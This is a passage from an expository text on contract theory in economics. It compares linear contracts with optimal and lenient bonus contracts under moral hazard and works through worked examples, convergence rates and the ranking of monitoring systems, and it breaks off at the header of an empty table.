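3. If the line slopes upwards, removing its fixed payment leaves a linear contract that induces the same action at no greater cost. If it is flat or slopes downwards, the agent takes the costless action, and the principal does at least as well by paying nothing.

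Suppose the firm in the sales example knows only that the two levels of effort bring in 4 and 6 on average, and that an order may not arrive at all. A bonus of 3 for a large order no longer guarantees the firm 3.5. Moderate effort might bring the large order with probability 4/7 and high effort with probability 6/7, with no order otherwise. The salesperson would then choose moderate effort, and the firm would earn 4 − 12/7, or about 2.29. Paying the salesperson a share of 1/4 or 1/2 would still earn the firm 3.

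### Losses that grow with the number of actions

When the principal knows the distributions, the best linear contract still earns at least 1/K of the first-best payoff. The proof adds up the peaks of the principal's payoff, which is a sawtooth function of the agent's share of output.

1. At the share where the agent switches to a costlier action, the agent is indifferent between the old action and the new one. The whole increase in surplus therefore goes to the principal.
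2. This increase cannot exceed the principal's total payoff at that share, which in turn cannot exceed the payoff from the best linear contract.
3. The first-best payoff is the surplus from the costless action plus at most K − 1 such increases. The principal can obtain the first of these amounts with a share of zero, so the total is at most K times the best linear payoff.

Dütting and colleagues also construct a problem in which the loss is almost this large. In the version below, each action produces a fixed output, ten times that of the previous action.

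| Output | Cost | Surplus | Lowest share that induces the action | Principal's payoff at that share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 8.1 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 100 | 97.2 | 2.8 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 996.3 | 3.7 | 0.999 | 1 |

Every linear contract earns the principal at most 1. Because output reveals the action, the principal could pay 996.3 for an output of 1,000 and nothing for any other output. That contract earns 3.7, the first-best payoff. If each output were 1,000 times the previous one instead of 10 times, the best contract would earn 3.997 and the best linear contract would still earn 1. With K actions, the ratio of the best contract's payoff to the best linear contract's approaches K as the factor between outputs grows.

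The geometric spacing matters because a linear contract pays the agent a share of all output, including what the agent would have produced anyway. Each step up adds less than one unit of surplus, so the agent needs nearly all of the extra output to cover the extra cost. To offer that share, the principal must give up nearly all of the other output too. Output rises tenfold at each step, but the fraction the principal keeps falls tenfold, so the principal's profit stays the same.

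The upper limit of K on the loss against the first-best also holds against the best contract, which can't earn more than the first-best. In the example, the best contract earns as much as the first-best, so the linear contract's loss is the same against both. The factor of K is therefore right for both benchmarks. It remains right even if higher output is always stronger evidence of a costlier action.

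Narrow ranges of output or cost also limit the loss. If the highest average output is H times the lowest, the loss factor is at most of order log H. This is because the actions can be sorted into about log₂ H groups, within which average output varies by less than a factor of two, and each group adds at most twice the best linear payoff to the first-best payoff. For example, with ten actions whose outputs double from 1 to 512, the same construction gives a payoff of 5.5 under the best contract and 1 under the best linear one. A similar limit holds for the range of costs. The loss is therefore large only when there are many actions and both output and cost vary enormously. The earlier example also has very thin margins, since even the best contract earns only 3.7 on an output of 1,000.

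More flexible contracts may not do much better than linear ones. Dütting and colleagues show that even the best contract in which pay never falls as output rises can lose a factor close to K − 1 against the best contract of any form.

### Uncertainty about the agent's costs

The bad example requires the agent's costs to be just below the value of the output. If all the costs were half as large, a share of about 0.5 would induce the last action and leave the principal with about 500. If they were instead 1% larger than in the example, that action would cost more than it produced. *Approximate Optimality of Linear Contracts Under Uncertainty* (Alon, Dütting and colleagues, 2022) shows that such cases no longer matter when the principal is uncertain enough about the agent's costs.

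In the simplest version of their model, each action requires a known amount of effort, and the agent has a private cost θ per unit of effort. The principal knows only the distribution of θ, which runs from θ_min to θ_max. Let W(a, b) be the expected first-best surplus from agents whose cost lies between a and b. The main condition, which Alon and colleagues call a thin tail, is

W(θ_min, κ) ≤ (1 − η) · W(θ_min, θ_max)

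The condition requires that agents with costs below some level κ account for at most a fraction 1 − η of the total surplus. It fails when nearly all the surplus comes from agents with almost the lowest possible cost, because the principal then effectively knows the cost of the agents who generate that surplus.

Let θ_q be the cost level that a fraction q of agents do not exceed. If the condition holds with κ = θ_q/β, a linear contract with share β earns the principal at least (1 − β)ηq of the first-best surplus, which is what the principal would earn by observing both the agent's cost and the action. Suppose 40% of agents have a cost of at most 1, and agents with costs below 2 account for at most half of the surplus. A share of 1/2 then earns the principal at least 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 10%, of the first-best surplus, however many actions there are.

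The proof compares agents with different costs. An agent with cost βθ who receives a share β of output chooses the action that maximises βR − βθγ, where R is average output and γ is effort. This is β times the surplus that an agent with cost θ would create, so the action is first-best for the agent with cost θ. The principal keeps a fraction 1 − β of the output, which is at least 1 − β of that surplus because surplus is output minus the cost of effort. Profit from low-cost agents therefore makes up for the surplus the principal fails to capture from high-cost ones. Agents near θ_min have no lower-cost counterparts, but the condition ensures that they contribute little of the total surplus.

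The ten per cent guarantee is weak, but knowing more about the distribution of costs improves it. If costs start at zero and higher costs are never more likely than lower ones, a linear contract earns at least a quarter of the first-best surplus and at least half of what the best contract earns. If costs are uniformly distributed from zero and the costliest agents are not worth employing, a linear contract is exactly optimal.

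A wide spread of costs does not by itself guarantee that a linear contract does well. Alon and colleagues consider costs spread evenly from 1 to 100, where producing output y takes effort proportional to y^λ. If λ is 1.01, agents with costs between 1 and 2 account for at least 99.8% of the surplus, and the best linear contract earns at most 0.4% of the first-best. If λ is 3 or more, the best linear contract earns at least 18.5% of the first-best.

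Debt contracts have no comparable guarantee, even under the same condition. Suppose an agent can choose among ten projects that take almost no effort. Each usually returns 1 but has a small chance of a much larger return. The best project has a 10% chance of returning 100, for an average return of 10.9. The second has a 0.09% chance of returning 10,000, the third has a 0.0008% chance of returning 1,000,000, and so on, with the average return falling by about 1 each time.

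- If the principal takes the first 10 of any return, the agent chooses the best project, but the principal earns only 1.9.
- If the principal takes the first 50, the agent prefers the 0.09% chance of 10,000, because most of that prize lies above 50. The principal then earns about 1.04.

The same problem arises for the other projects, and no debt contract earns the principal more than 3. If a linear contract gives the agent a tiny share, the agent chooses the best project and the principal keeps nearly 10.9. Uncertainty about costs doesn't help the debt contract, because costs barely affect the agent's choice.

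### Agents who differ in what they can produce

Private information can also make linear contracts perform worse. *Contracts under Moral Hazard and Adverse Selection* (Guruganesh, Schneider and Wang, 2020) studies agents who all have the same costs, but the same action produces different results for different types of agent. With J types, the best linear contract earns at least a fraction of order 1/(K log J) of the first-best surplus, and in some problems no more than that. Choosing the best share for one type guarantees only a fraction of order 1/(KJ).

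The first-best is a demanding benchmark because it assumes that the principal knows the agent's type. Some of the loss comes from not knowing the type, and changing the contract's shape could not recover that part. But the best linear contract can also lose a factor of order K log J against the best single contract offered to all types, so the restriction to linear contracts can cause just as large a loss.

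The best share for a linear contract is easy to compute, but finding that best single contract may be impractical. Guruganesh and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can always get within some fixed percentage of its profit, even with five actions.

### Typical losses

Worst cases are a poor guide to how much an ordinary employer would lose. In *On the Performance of Linear Contracts*, Bose, Pal and Sappington (2007) calculated the loss across a wide range of problems with continuous effort and a risk-averse agent who starts with no wealth. Linear contracts earned at least 90% of the best contract's profit when effort was productive enough and the principal's profit was not tiny relative to the agent's outside option. The published version (Bose, Pal and Sappington 2011) puts the figure at 95%.

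These numbers make linear contracts look better than they are, because the 2007 version counts a contract as linear even if it pays nothing below a threshold and a constant rate above it. In one typical case, the agent receives nothing for output below 4.09 and 87.9% of any output above that. This contract earns 99% of the best contract's profit, while one that pays a constant share of all output earns only 49%. The threshold helps because it lets the principal offer a much higher rate above it. Both contracts give the agent about a quarter of output on average, but the one with the threshold induces twice as much effort. However, the threshold also rewards the agent for gambling, which the model leaves out.

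In the main example of *On the Design and Performance of Piece-Rate Contracts* (Bose, Pal and Sappington, 2009), the best constant share is 25% and earns 56% of the best contract's profit. The 56% rises to 92% when effort is very unproductive and falls to 41% when it is very productive. It also rises at first as the agent's outside option improves, reaching 98% in one case, because the principal must then pay the agent well under any contract. The paper also cites an estimate by Ferrall and Shearer that a coal-mining firm with a linear bonus scheme gave up about half the profit it could have made.

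### Guaranteed fractions and convergence

A linear contract that guarantees a fraction of the first-best need not converge to it. If the firm in the sales example also received many independent reports on the salesperson's effort, it would earn close to 4 under the best contract, which would use those reports. It would still earn only 3 by paying a share of the order's value, because that payment does not depend on the reports.

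Convergence to the first-best does not guarantee a fixed fraction of it either. Suppose the first-best payoff is 4 and a contract's gap is 400/n once n reaches 100. The contract earns nothing at n = 100 but 99% of the first-best at n = 10,000. In another problem the gap might be 40,000/n, and the contract would need a hundred times as many measurements to do as well. A convergence result holds for each problem separately as n grows, so there may be no single n at which the contract earns even 1% of the first-best in every problem.

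## Why does a linear contract's gap shrink in proportion to 1/n?

A linear contract exposes the agent to the noise left in the average of the measurements, and the risk premium for bearing that noise is roughly proportional to its variance. Averaging n independent measurements divides the variance by n, and so divides the gap by about n.

### From variance to the gap

Let v be the agent's utility from pay, which depends on the signals. As before, h(v) is the wage that yields utility v, c(a) is the agent's disutility from the intended action a, and the outside option is worth zero.

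1. When IR binds, the agent's utility from pay averages exactly c(a), so E[v] = c(a).
2. The flat first-best wage, h(c(a)), therefore equals h(E[v]).
3. Under the actual contract, the principal pays E[h(v)] on average, so the gap is E[h(v)] − h(E[v]).

Mathematicians call this difference the Jensen gap. It is positive because h curves upwards for a risk-averse agent. Each extra unit of utility costs more money than the last, so the principal spends more on rewards for good luck than it saves on equal penalties for bad luck. Close to its mean, h is almost a parabola, which gives the approximation

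gap ≈ ½ · h″(E[v]) · Var(v)

*Sharpening Jensen's Inequality* (Liao and Berg, 2017) shows that the true gap lies between half the smallest and half the largest value of h″, each multiplied by the variance. With log utility, for example, h″ equals the wage, so if the agent earns between 1 and 1.65, the gap is between 0.5 and 0.82 times the variance of utility. *Refinements of Jensen's Inequality for Twice-Differentiable Convex Functions with Bounded Hessian* (Mishra, 2026) shows that the error in the approximation is at most a sixth of the largest value of |h‴| times the average cubed distance of v from its mean. For an average of n well-behaved signals, that cubed distance shrinks like 1/n^1.5, so the error shrinks faster than the gap.

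In the factory example, a careful worker's utility from pay was 1.5 after a pass and −1 after a fail. Its variance is 0.8 × 0.2 × 2.5² = 1, and h″ is 0.5, so the formula gives 0.25, exactly the gap found earlier. Suppose the system scans each widget n times, and the factory sets pay so that the worker's utility is the average of 1.5 for every pass and −1 for every fail. Expected utility from pay is still 1 for a careful worker and 0 for a careless one, so the incentive to take care is unchanged. But the variance falls to 1/n, so the gap falls to 0.25/n, or 0.01 with 25 scans.

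A linear contract averages payments rather than utilities. But with many signals, pay is usually close to its mean, and utility is approximately linear in money near that mean. The variance of utility is therefore still of order 1/n.

The principal cannot reduce this variance further by weakening the reward as measurements accumulate. Rushing lowers the expected share of passes from 80% to 40% regardless of the number of scans, so the reward for a higher share has to stay about as strong. A bonus for passing a lenient test converges to the first-best faster when the agent has only a few distinct actions, because pay is flat across the results a careful worker usually gets.

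### An exact example with continuous effort

The earlier model of linear pay, with constant absolute risk aversion and normal noise, gives both the rate and the constant. Suppose effort a costs the agent ca²/2, each measurement equals a plus independent normal noise with variance s², and pay is α + β times the average of n measurements. Holmström points out that the average is a sufficient statistic when the noise is normal with known variance, so the principal loses no information about effort by ignoring the individual measurements.

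The average has variance s²/n, so the earlier formula for the best rate becomes β = 1/(1 + rcs²/n). With this cost function, as Georgiadis, in *Module 4*, a set of lecture notes on linear contracts, shows, the agent's effort is β/c, while first-best effort is 1/c. The gap from the first-best surplus of 1/(2c) has two parts:

- Lower effort reduces the surplus by (1 − β)²/(2c).
- The risk premium is rβ²s²/(2n).

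At the best rate, these add up to rs²/(2(n + rcs²)). The table uses r = 2 and c = s² = 1, which give a first-best surplus of 0.5.

| Measurements | Best rate | Loss from lower effort | Risk premium | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.2222 | 0.1111 | 0.3333 |
| 10 | 0.833 | 0.0139 | 0.0694 | 0.0833 |
| 100 | 0.980 | 0.0002 | 0.0096 | 0.0098 |

Lower effort accounts for two-thirds of the gap with one measurement but only about 2% with a hundred, where the risk premium accounts for nearly all the rest. The effort shortfall is of order 1/n, but the resulting loss is of order 1/n², because the last units of effort before the first-best cost almost as much as they produce. The risk premium shrinks more slowly, in proportion to 1/n, so it determines how fast the whole gap shrinks.

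The principal's share of the first-best surplus is n/(n + rcs²), which also equals the best rate. The principal therefore gets half of the first-best surplus with rcs² measurements and 95% with 19 times as many, which are 2 and 38 measurements in the example. Doubling the agent's risk aversion or the measure's variance doubles these numbers. The formulas depend on s² and n only through the ratio s²/n, so one measurement with a hundredth of the noise variance is as good as a hundred measurements.

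The gap closes only if the rate rises towards 1 as measurement improves. If a firm kept the rate at 1/2, its gap would be 0.125 + 0.25/n. At n = 100, the gap would be 0.1275, which is 13 times the gap at the best rate. A firm that always set the rate at 1 would induce first-best effort and have a gap of 1/n. With one measurement, that gap would be twice the first-best surplus, but with a hundred it would be 0.01, barely above the minimum. Using the best rate instead of 1 therefore adds a lot of surplus when there are few measurements, but almost none when there are many.

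All these figures are for linear contracts. With unlimited penalties, Mirrlees's scheme would come closer to the first-best even with one measurement. Liu and colleagues find that when effort is continuous and conditions exclude such schemes, no contract's gap shrinks faster than 1/n.

### The general result

Frick and colleagues prove in their Proposition 1 that linear contracts do no better than 1/n under a wide range of utility functions and signal distributions. The agent has a finite number of actions, the principal wants one particular action, and the n signals are independent. The proof also requires the following:

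- The agent is risk-averse, and h″ never falls below some positive number. Constant absolute risk aversion satisfies this condition.
- Pay has a floor, but the lowest wage is bad enough that the principal can make IR bind.
- Different actions produce different distributions of signals, but no signal rules out any action.
- At least one other action costs the agent less than the target, and none costs exactly the same.

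The gap under the best linear contract is then at least K′/n for some positive constant K′, apart from terms that shrink faster than 1/n. The gap is exactly of order 1/n if, also, the target action's signal distribution is not a mixture of the distributions under the other actions and the floor on pay is low enough.

The proof of the lower limit is by contradiction. Let b(x) be the payment for signal x, and let total pay be the average of these payments.

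1. Suppose the gap shrank faster than 1/n. The variance of utility would then shrink faster than 1/n, by the Jensen bounds, and so would the variance of pay.
2. The variance of pay is Var(b)/n, so Var(b) itself would have to approach zero. In other words, nearly every signal that is likely under the target action would earn the same payment.
3. Because no signal rules out any action, signals that become vanishingly rare under the target action do so under the other actions too. The agent would therefore earn almost the same amount whatever they did.
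4. The agent would choose a cheaper action, which violates IC.

To show that a linear contract can achieve the 1/n rate, Frick and colleagues look for payments that average the first-best wage if the agent takes the target action, and average too little to make any other action worthwhile. With unlimited data, these payments would achieve the first-best. With n signals, the principal adds an amount of order 1/n to every payment to cover the risk premium.

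They also calculate the gap exactly in an example with two actions. Each signal is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and its mean is 1 if the agent works and 0 if not. The agent's utility is 1 − exp(−0.1w), and working costs 0.8 units of utility, so the first-best wage is 16.1. Before counting the cost of work, the certainty equivalent of the agent's pay must be 16.1 higher if the agent works than if the agent shirks. Working raises the average signal by 1, so the contract must pay 16.1 per unit of the average signal, whatever n is. Pay then has a variance of 16.1²/n, or about 259/n, and the risk premium is 0.1 × 259/(2n), or about 12.95/n. With one signal, the premium adds 80% to the first-best wage. With 10 signals it is 1.3, and with 100 it is 0.13.

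None of this gap comes from lower effort, since the agent either works or doesn't. The constant is also large because the wage is large relative to the agent's tolerance for risk. Normal signals can be arbitrarily bad, so pay in this example could fall below any floor. Frick and colleagues note that the gap remains of order 1/n if the contract pays the floor whenever pay would otherwise fall below it.

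### When more signals do not rescue a linear contract

The condition about mixtures rules out cases where no linear contract can induce the target action. Suppose an instructor can neglect a course, teach it rigorously, or make it easy and entertaining, and each student leaves a positive or negative review.

| Action | Cost to the instructor | Chance of a positive review |
|---|---|---|
| Neglect | 0 | 40% |
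| Rigorous teaching | 2 | 60% |
| Entertaining teaching | 1 | 80% |

The university wants rigorous teaching. If it pays more for positive reviews than for negative ones, the teacher earns more with less effort by entertaining the students than by teaching them rigorously. If it pays more for negative reviews, neglect earns more and takes no effort. Equal payments also lead to neglect. This holds for any number of reviews n and any attitude to risk, so no linear contract leads to rigorous teaching.

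Each review is as likely to be positive under rigorous teaching as under a coin toss between neglect and entertainment. A linear contract's average payment for rigorous teaching is therefore halfway between its payments for the other two, and can't exceed both. With enough reviews, a nonlinear contract can pay more for rigorous teaching than for either alternative. With 100 reviews, for instance, the university could pay a bonus if between 50 and 70 are positive. Rigorous teaching would earn the bonus about 97% of the time, and either alternative less than 3% of the time.

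With only one review, nonlinear contracts don't help either. Dütting and colleagues cite a theorem by Hermalin and Katz that a contract can induce an action unless some mixture of other actions produces the same distribution of outcomes at a lower average cost. Here the coin toss is such a mixture, because it produces the same distribution as rigorous teaching but costs 0.5 on average instead of 2.

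The theorem also shows that a mixture alone does not rule out the 1/n rate. If entertaining teaching cost 3 and rigorous teaching cost 1, the coin toss would cost 1.5, more than rigorous teaching. A risk-neutral instructor would then teach rigorously if the university paid, say, 7 times the share of positive reviews, because moving from neglect to rigorous teaching would add 1.4 to average pay at a cost of 1, while moving from there to entertaining teaching would add another 1.4 at a cost of 2. Frick and colleagues' condition is therefore sufficient for the 1/n rate but not necessary.

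A university with only one review could still gain by being vague about which outcome it will reward. *Ambiguous Contracts* (Dütting, Feldman and colleagues, 2023) analyses this mechanism for agents who assume the worst. In the original example, the university could announce that it will pay either 12 for a positive review or 18 for a negative one, without revealing which. Rigorous teaching earns 7.2 on average under both rules, while neglect might earn only 4.8 and entertainment only 3.6. After costs, rigorous teaching has the best worst case. The mechanism fails if the instructor can toss a coin between neglect and entertainment, which also guarantees 7.2 on average and costs less. It also brings no gain if the principal may use only contracts that pay a share of output, because the agent would expect the lowest share.

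The floor on pay can be just as serious an obstacle. Suppose the agent with a first-best wage of 16.1 is judged not by normal signals but by scans that pass 80% of careful widgets and 40% of rushed ones. For a linear contract to approach the first-best, pay must average 16.1 for careful work and no more than 0 for rushed work. The least severe such contract pays 24.1 times the share of scans passed, minus 16.1 times the share failed.

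Suppose instead that pay cannot fall below −10. Raising the payment for a pass does not make up for the weaker penalty, because rushed widgets also pass 40% of the time and a well-paid worker values extra money less. With many scans, no linear contract induces care, however much it pays for a pass. A binary contract can still approach the first-best, because its lower wage only needs to be about zero.

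### Measurements with shared errors

The 1/n rate assumes that errors average out. But a miscalibrated camera distorts every scan it takes, and a noisy classroom can lower every student's review. If the errors in any two measurements have positive correlation ρ, the variance of the average is s²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. The n measurements are then only as informative as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, a number that never exceeds 1/ρ.

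If measurements have a correlation of 0.1, a hundred of them provide about as much information as nine independent ones. In the example with continuous effort, the gap at n = 100 is then 0.090, compared with 0.0098 for independent measurements. Even an unlimited number of correlated measurements would be equivalent to only ten independent ones and leave a gap of 0.083, so adding a second camera could reduce the gap more than taking a thousand more scans with the first.

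Correlation between measurement errors does less harm when it fades with time. Suppose successive errors have a correlation of 0.5, errors two measurements apart have a correlation of 0.25, and so on. For large n, n of these measurements are about as informative as n/3 independent ones. The gap is about 0.028 at n = 100, and it still shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

The principal can sometimes remove a shared error by comparing agents. Holmström explains that another agent's results are useful when they provide information about the conditions both agents faced. Suppose the correlation of 0.1 comes from a disturbance that affects two instructors equally, and each has 100 reviews. Paying one instructor according to the difference between the two averages cancels the disturbance but adds the other instructor's independent noise. The gap falls from 0.090 to 0.017. However, Holmström warns that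 such comparisons can discourage coworkers from cooperating or encourage them to collude.

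## With a few distinct actions, why does a bonus beat a linear contract?

A linear contract varies pay with the measurements even when they leave little doubt about what the agent did. In the factory, where careful widgets pass 80% of scans and rushed ones pass 40%, a widget that passes 19 or 21 scans out of 25 was almost certainly made carefully. A linear contract still pays more for 21 passes than for 19, which exposes a careful worker to needless risk. A bonus for passing a test can pay the same for both results.

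Frick and colleagues prove that when the agent has only a few distinct actions, the gap under a well-designed bonus shrinks exponentially as measurements accumulate. No contract has a faster exponential rate. The paper's latest version dates from July 2024, and Ishii, one of its three authors, lists it as a working paper.

### The theorem

The assumptions are essentially the same as for the 1/n result for linear contracts. They include a finite set of actions, a risk-averse agent and a wage floor low enough for IR to bind. A technical condition also limits how often extremely strong evidence occurs.

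The rate depends on the KL divergence between a cheaper action a and the target action a*. If P(x | a) is the probability of signal x under action a, then

KL(a, a*) = Σ P(x | a) · ln[P(x | a)/P(x | a*)]

where the sum runs over all possible signals. This is the average strength of the evidence that one signal gives against the target action when the agent has in fact taken action a. For rushing and taking care, it is 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.8) + 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.2), or about 0.382.

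Theorem 1 of Frick and colleagues gives the same formula for the best contract of any form and for the best binary contract:

gap = exp(−n · min KL(a, a*) + o(n))

The minimum is over all actions that cost the agent less than the target, and o(n) stands for terms that grow more slowly than n. Costlier actions don't matter, because the bonus barely covers the cost of the target action. In the factory, each extra scan eventually cuts the gap by about 32%. The gap under a linear contract is of order 1/n, so the hundredth scan cuts it by about 1%.

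Two gaps that differ by a factor of ten, or even by a factor of n, have the same exponential rate, so the formula allows the best contract to do much better than a bonus at any given n. Frick and colleagues measure this possible advantage in terms of data. A bonus based on 1% more signals, or any other percentage more, however small, beats the best contract of any form once n is large enough.

The result also holds for some signals that are not independent, such as repeated measurements whose errors fade over time, and for a single measurement that becomes increasingly precise. It does not cover errors that every measurement shares, such as those from the miscalibrated camera.

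### Why the pass mark should be lenient

A careful widget fails the test with probability φ (a false failure), and a rushed widget passes it with probability ψ (a false pass).

1. Taking care raises the chance of the bonus by 1 − φ − ψ. Care costs the worker 1 unit of utility, so the bonus must be worth 1/(1 − φ − ψ) to the worker.
2. The utility of a careful worker then has variance φ(1 − φ)/(1 − φ − ψ)².
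3. In the factory example, the gap is a quarter of this variance.

If carefully made widgets never fail, careful workers always get the bonus and bear no risk, so the variance is zero even if many rushed widgets pass. False passes make rushing more attractive, but the factory can offset this with a larger bonus. When false failures are rare, letting half of all rushed widgets pass instead of none quadruples the variance, while making false failures a thousand times rarer divides it by about a thousand.

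The table shows three pass marks for a widget that the system scans 25 times. For comparison, the nearly linear contract from the previous section, which averages the worker's utility over the scans, has a gap of 0.01.

| Passes needed for the bonus | Careful widgets that fail | Rushed widgets that pass | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 38% | 0.005% | 0.155 |
| 16 | 1.7% | 1.3% | 0.0045 |
| 11 | 0.0014% | 41% | 0.00001 |

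Setting the mark at 20, the average score of a careful widget, makes the bonus far worse than the nearly linear contract. A mark of 16 keeps both kinds of mistake rare but only about halves the gap. With a mark of 11, just above the average for a rushed widget, the gap almost disappears. The factory pays 1.25, almost exactly the first-best wage, for 11 or more passes and charges the worker 0.58 otherwise. Two in five rushed widgets would earn the bonus, but the risk of losing it is enough to deter rushing.

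A widget that passes exactly 10 of its 25 scans is typical of rushed work. Care makes each pass twice as likely and each fail a third as likely, so a careful widget is 2¹⁰/3¹⁵, or about 1/14,000, times as likely as a rushed one to have this record. This ratio is exactly exp(−25 × KL), which is where the KL divergence comes from. The most lenient test fails a careful widget only if it looks like a typical rushed one, so the probability of a false failure shrinks at the rate in the theorem.

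The factory can't keep lowering the mark to make false failures rarer. If the mark stayed below 40% of the scans, nearly all rushed widgets would pass once there were many scans. Only a huge penalty for failing could then deter rushing, and the floor on pay rules that out. Mirrlees's scheme uses huge penalties that a shirker would rarely suffer, whereas the contracts in Theorem 1 use moderate penalties that a shirker would suffer often.

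Some employers do set lenient targets. Frick and colleagues cite a 1998 survey by Joseph and Kalwani of firms that pay bonuses to salespeople. The firms most often answered that 75% to 100% of their salespeople received one. Frick and colleagues also mention another form of binary contract, a flat wage with a threat of dismissal for poor performance. The evidence fits the theory but doesn't confirm it, since a firm might also pay most of its staff a bonus to keep them from leaving.

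### Why no other contract has a faster rate

Counting passes works for scans because each scan has only two results. With richer signals, the principal uses L, the average of the signals' log-likelihood scores. Each signal x scores ln[P(x | a*)/P(x | a)], which is positive if x is more likely under the target action a* and negative if it is more likely under the easier action a. In the factory, a pass scores 0.69 and a fail scores −1.10. The expected score is 0.33 for careful work and −0.38 for rushed work, and L approaches the value for the work actually done as the number of scans grows.

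The gap shrinks at the same exponential rate as the variance of the worker's utility, so the question is how fast any contract can reduce this variance.

1. With probability of roughly exp(−0.382n), a careful widget gets a score typical of rushed work.
2. If pay at that score stayed clearly below the usual pay for careful work, this event alone would contribute variance of about the same order.
3. A contract whose variance shrank at a faster exponential rate would therefore have to pay nearly the same for typical rushed scores as for typical careful ones.
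4. The worker would then rush, which violates IC.

The best contract therefore keeps pay flat over as wide a range of scores as incentive compatibility allows. This range must include the expected score for careful work, since most of a careful worker's results fall near it, and can extend down almost to the expected score for rushed work. Under a linear contract, pay rises with the score everywhere, even at 0.33, so ordinary variation in the scans keeps the variance of pay at order 1/n.

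When several actions cost the agent less than the target, the agent earns the bonus only by passing a separate test against each of them. Suppose the university wants rigorous teaching, and the chance of a positive review is 40% for neglect, 60% for rigour and 80% for entertainment. A lenient contract would pay the bonus for between 41 and 79 positive reviews out of 100. A rigorous instructor would miss this bonus about 6 times in 100,000, compared with about 3 times in 100 under the earlier range of 50 to 70. The KL divergence from rigorous teaching is 0.081 for neglect and 0.092 for entertainment, so neglect is slightly harder to detect and therefore determines how fast the gap shrinks.

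Frick and colleagues also prove, in their Proposition 2, that the best contract itself approaches a lenient binary form as n grows. The reason is visible in the textbook formula. With two actions, the formula becomes

1/u′(w) = λ + κ(1 − e^(−nL))

where λ is again the value of relaxing IR and κ is the value of relaxing IC. If no wage above the floor satisfies the formula, the agent gets the floor. As measurement improves, IC becomes easier to satisfy, and in the factory κ shrinks at the exponential rate e^(−0.382n). The term κe^(−nL) therefore behaves like e^(−n(L + 0.382)).

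- If L is above −0.382, this term vanishes as n grows, and pay no longer depends on the score.
- If L is below −0.382, the term grows without limit, and pay drops to the floor.

The cutoff of −0.382 is the expected score for rushed work, so the pass mark is as lenient as the one in Theorem 1. The penalty for failing is harsher, because pay falls all the way to the floor, but this does not improve the exponential rate. Proposition 2 doesn't show how quickly the best contract takes on this form, so the best contract for a modest number of signals may look quite different.

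### Choosing between monitoring systems

Theorem 1 also implies that, with enough signals, the principal earns more from the monitoring system with the higher minimum KL divergence, whatever the agent's attitude to risk. This holds even if that system is only slightly better and she uses a simple bonus with it, but the best contract with the worse system. The agent's costs affect the ranking only by determining which actions are less costly than the target.

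Frick and colleagues illustrate the ranking with two systems that have the same error rates in reverse. Applied to the factory, they would look like this:

| System | Careful widgets that pass a scan | Rushed widgets that pass a scan | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precise bad news | 99% | 20% | 3.2 |
| Precise good news | 80% | 1% | 1.5 |

Under the first system, a failed scan is strong evidence of rushing, because rushed widgets fail 80 times as often as careful ones, while a pass is weaker evidence of care. Under the second, a pass is strong evidence of care and a fail is weaker evidence of rushing. The first system is better for incentives because it rarely makes careful work look rushed. For large n, the second needs about twice as many scans for a similar gap. With many scans, an inspector who only wanted to learn how the worker had behaved would find the two systems equally useful,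 according to a ranking by Moscarini and Smith (2002) that Frick and colleagues cite.

Wong, an economist at the University of Pittsburgh, reaches a related conclusion about long-term employment. In Wong's model, the principal chooses what to monitor over time, and the best monitoring produces occasional bad news that leads to immediate dismissal. This news is never conclusive, but it becomes more precise and less frequent the longer the job lasts.

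The ranking of the two scanning systems can change when there are few signals. With a single scan, the gap for the risk-averse worker in the factory example is 0.004 under the bad-news system and 0.064 under the good-news system. But for a risk-neutral worker whose pay cannot fall below zero, the good-news system is cheaper. Care raises the chance of a pass by 79 percentage points under either system, so the factory must offer a bonus of 1.27. A careful worker collects it 99% of the time under the bad-news system, for average pay of 1.25, and 80% of the time under the good-news system, for average pay of 1.01.

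In Xia's (2026) *Comparisons of Experiments in Moral Hazard Problems*, the agent's action affects an outcome, and the principal sees only a noisy report of that outcome. Xia asks when, for a fixed amount of data, one kind of report is at least as cheap as another for every target action, cost function and attitude to risk. Suppose the principal assigns the agent between 0 and 1 units of utility after each report, which gives the agent an expected utility for each outcome. One kind of report is at least as cheap as another if it allows every combination of these expected utilities that the other allows.

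With only two outcomes, this test is equivalent to the statistician David Blackwell's classic criterion, under which one report is better than another if adding noise to it could reproduce the other. Neither scanning system passes this test against the other, so Xia's ranking doesn't place either one higher.

Xia's own example shows why general rankings are difficult. A project can turn out "left" or "right", and a firm wants its worker to make "right" certain. It can choose among three kinds of report:

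- The first is always informative, and is correct 70% of the time.
- The second is uninformative half the time, and is otherwise correct 80% of the time.
- The third is equally likely to be strong or weak. Strong reports are correct 80% of the time and weak ones 60%.

If the worker is risk-neutral and pay cannot be negative, the firm pays 3.5 on average with the first report but only 2.67 with the second, which lets it reserve the bonus for a more reliable signal. If the worker's utility is the square root of pay, the second report costs more than the first, 17.8 compared with 17.5, because the firm must concentrate pay in a larger but rarer bonus, which is expensive when the worker dislikes risk. With the third report, the cost falls to 15.5 because the firm can also pay a small bonus after a weak report. The third report is never worse than the second, since the firm could ignore the weak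 reports.

Suppose now that the worker can only make "left" certain or make "right" certain, and that the firm receives many independent reports. The KL divergences are 0.34, 0.42 and 0.46, so the third report is best and the first is worst for any risk-averse worker to whom Theorem 1 applies. The KL ranking orders almost every pair, but the firm can't rely on it with little data, whereas Xia's test is valid for any amount of data but leaves many pairs unranked.

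### How many measurements a bonus needs

A convergence rate doesn't determine how large either contract's gap is at any particular n, so the bonus might beat the linear contract only when there are so many signals that both gaps are too small to matter. Frick and colleagues address this by calculating the gaps in their example with normally distributed signals.

This is the example in which work costs the agent 0.8 units of utility and raises the average signal from 0 to 1, the first-best wage is about 16.1, and the linear contract's gap is 12.95/n. The alternative is a bonus for an average signal above zero, which is the expected result for an agent who shirks. For n of at least 5, Frick and colleagues show that the gap under this bonus is at most

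16e^(−n/2)/(0.2 − 2e^(−n/2))

This upper bound is 0.58 for 10 signals and 0.004 for 20. The exponent is −n/2 because the KL divergence between the two signal distributions is 1/2. The actual gaps in the table are smaller than the bound. The last column is for a stricter bonus, with a cutoff halfway between the two means.

| Signals | Linear contract | Bonus for an average above 0 | Bonus for an average above 0.5 |
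|---|---|---|---|
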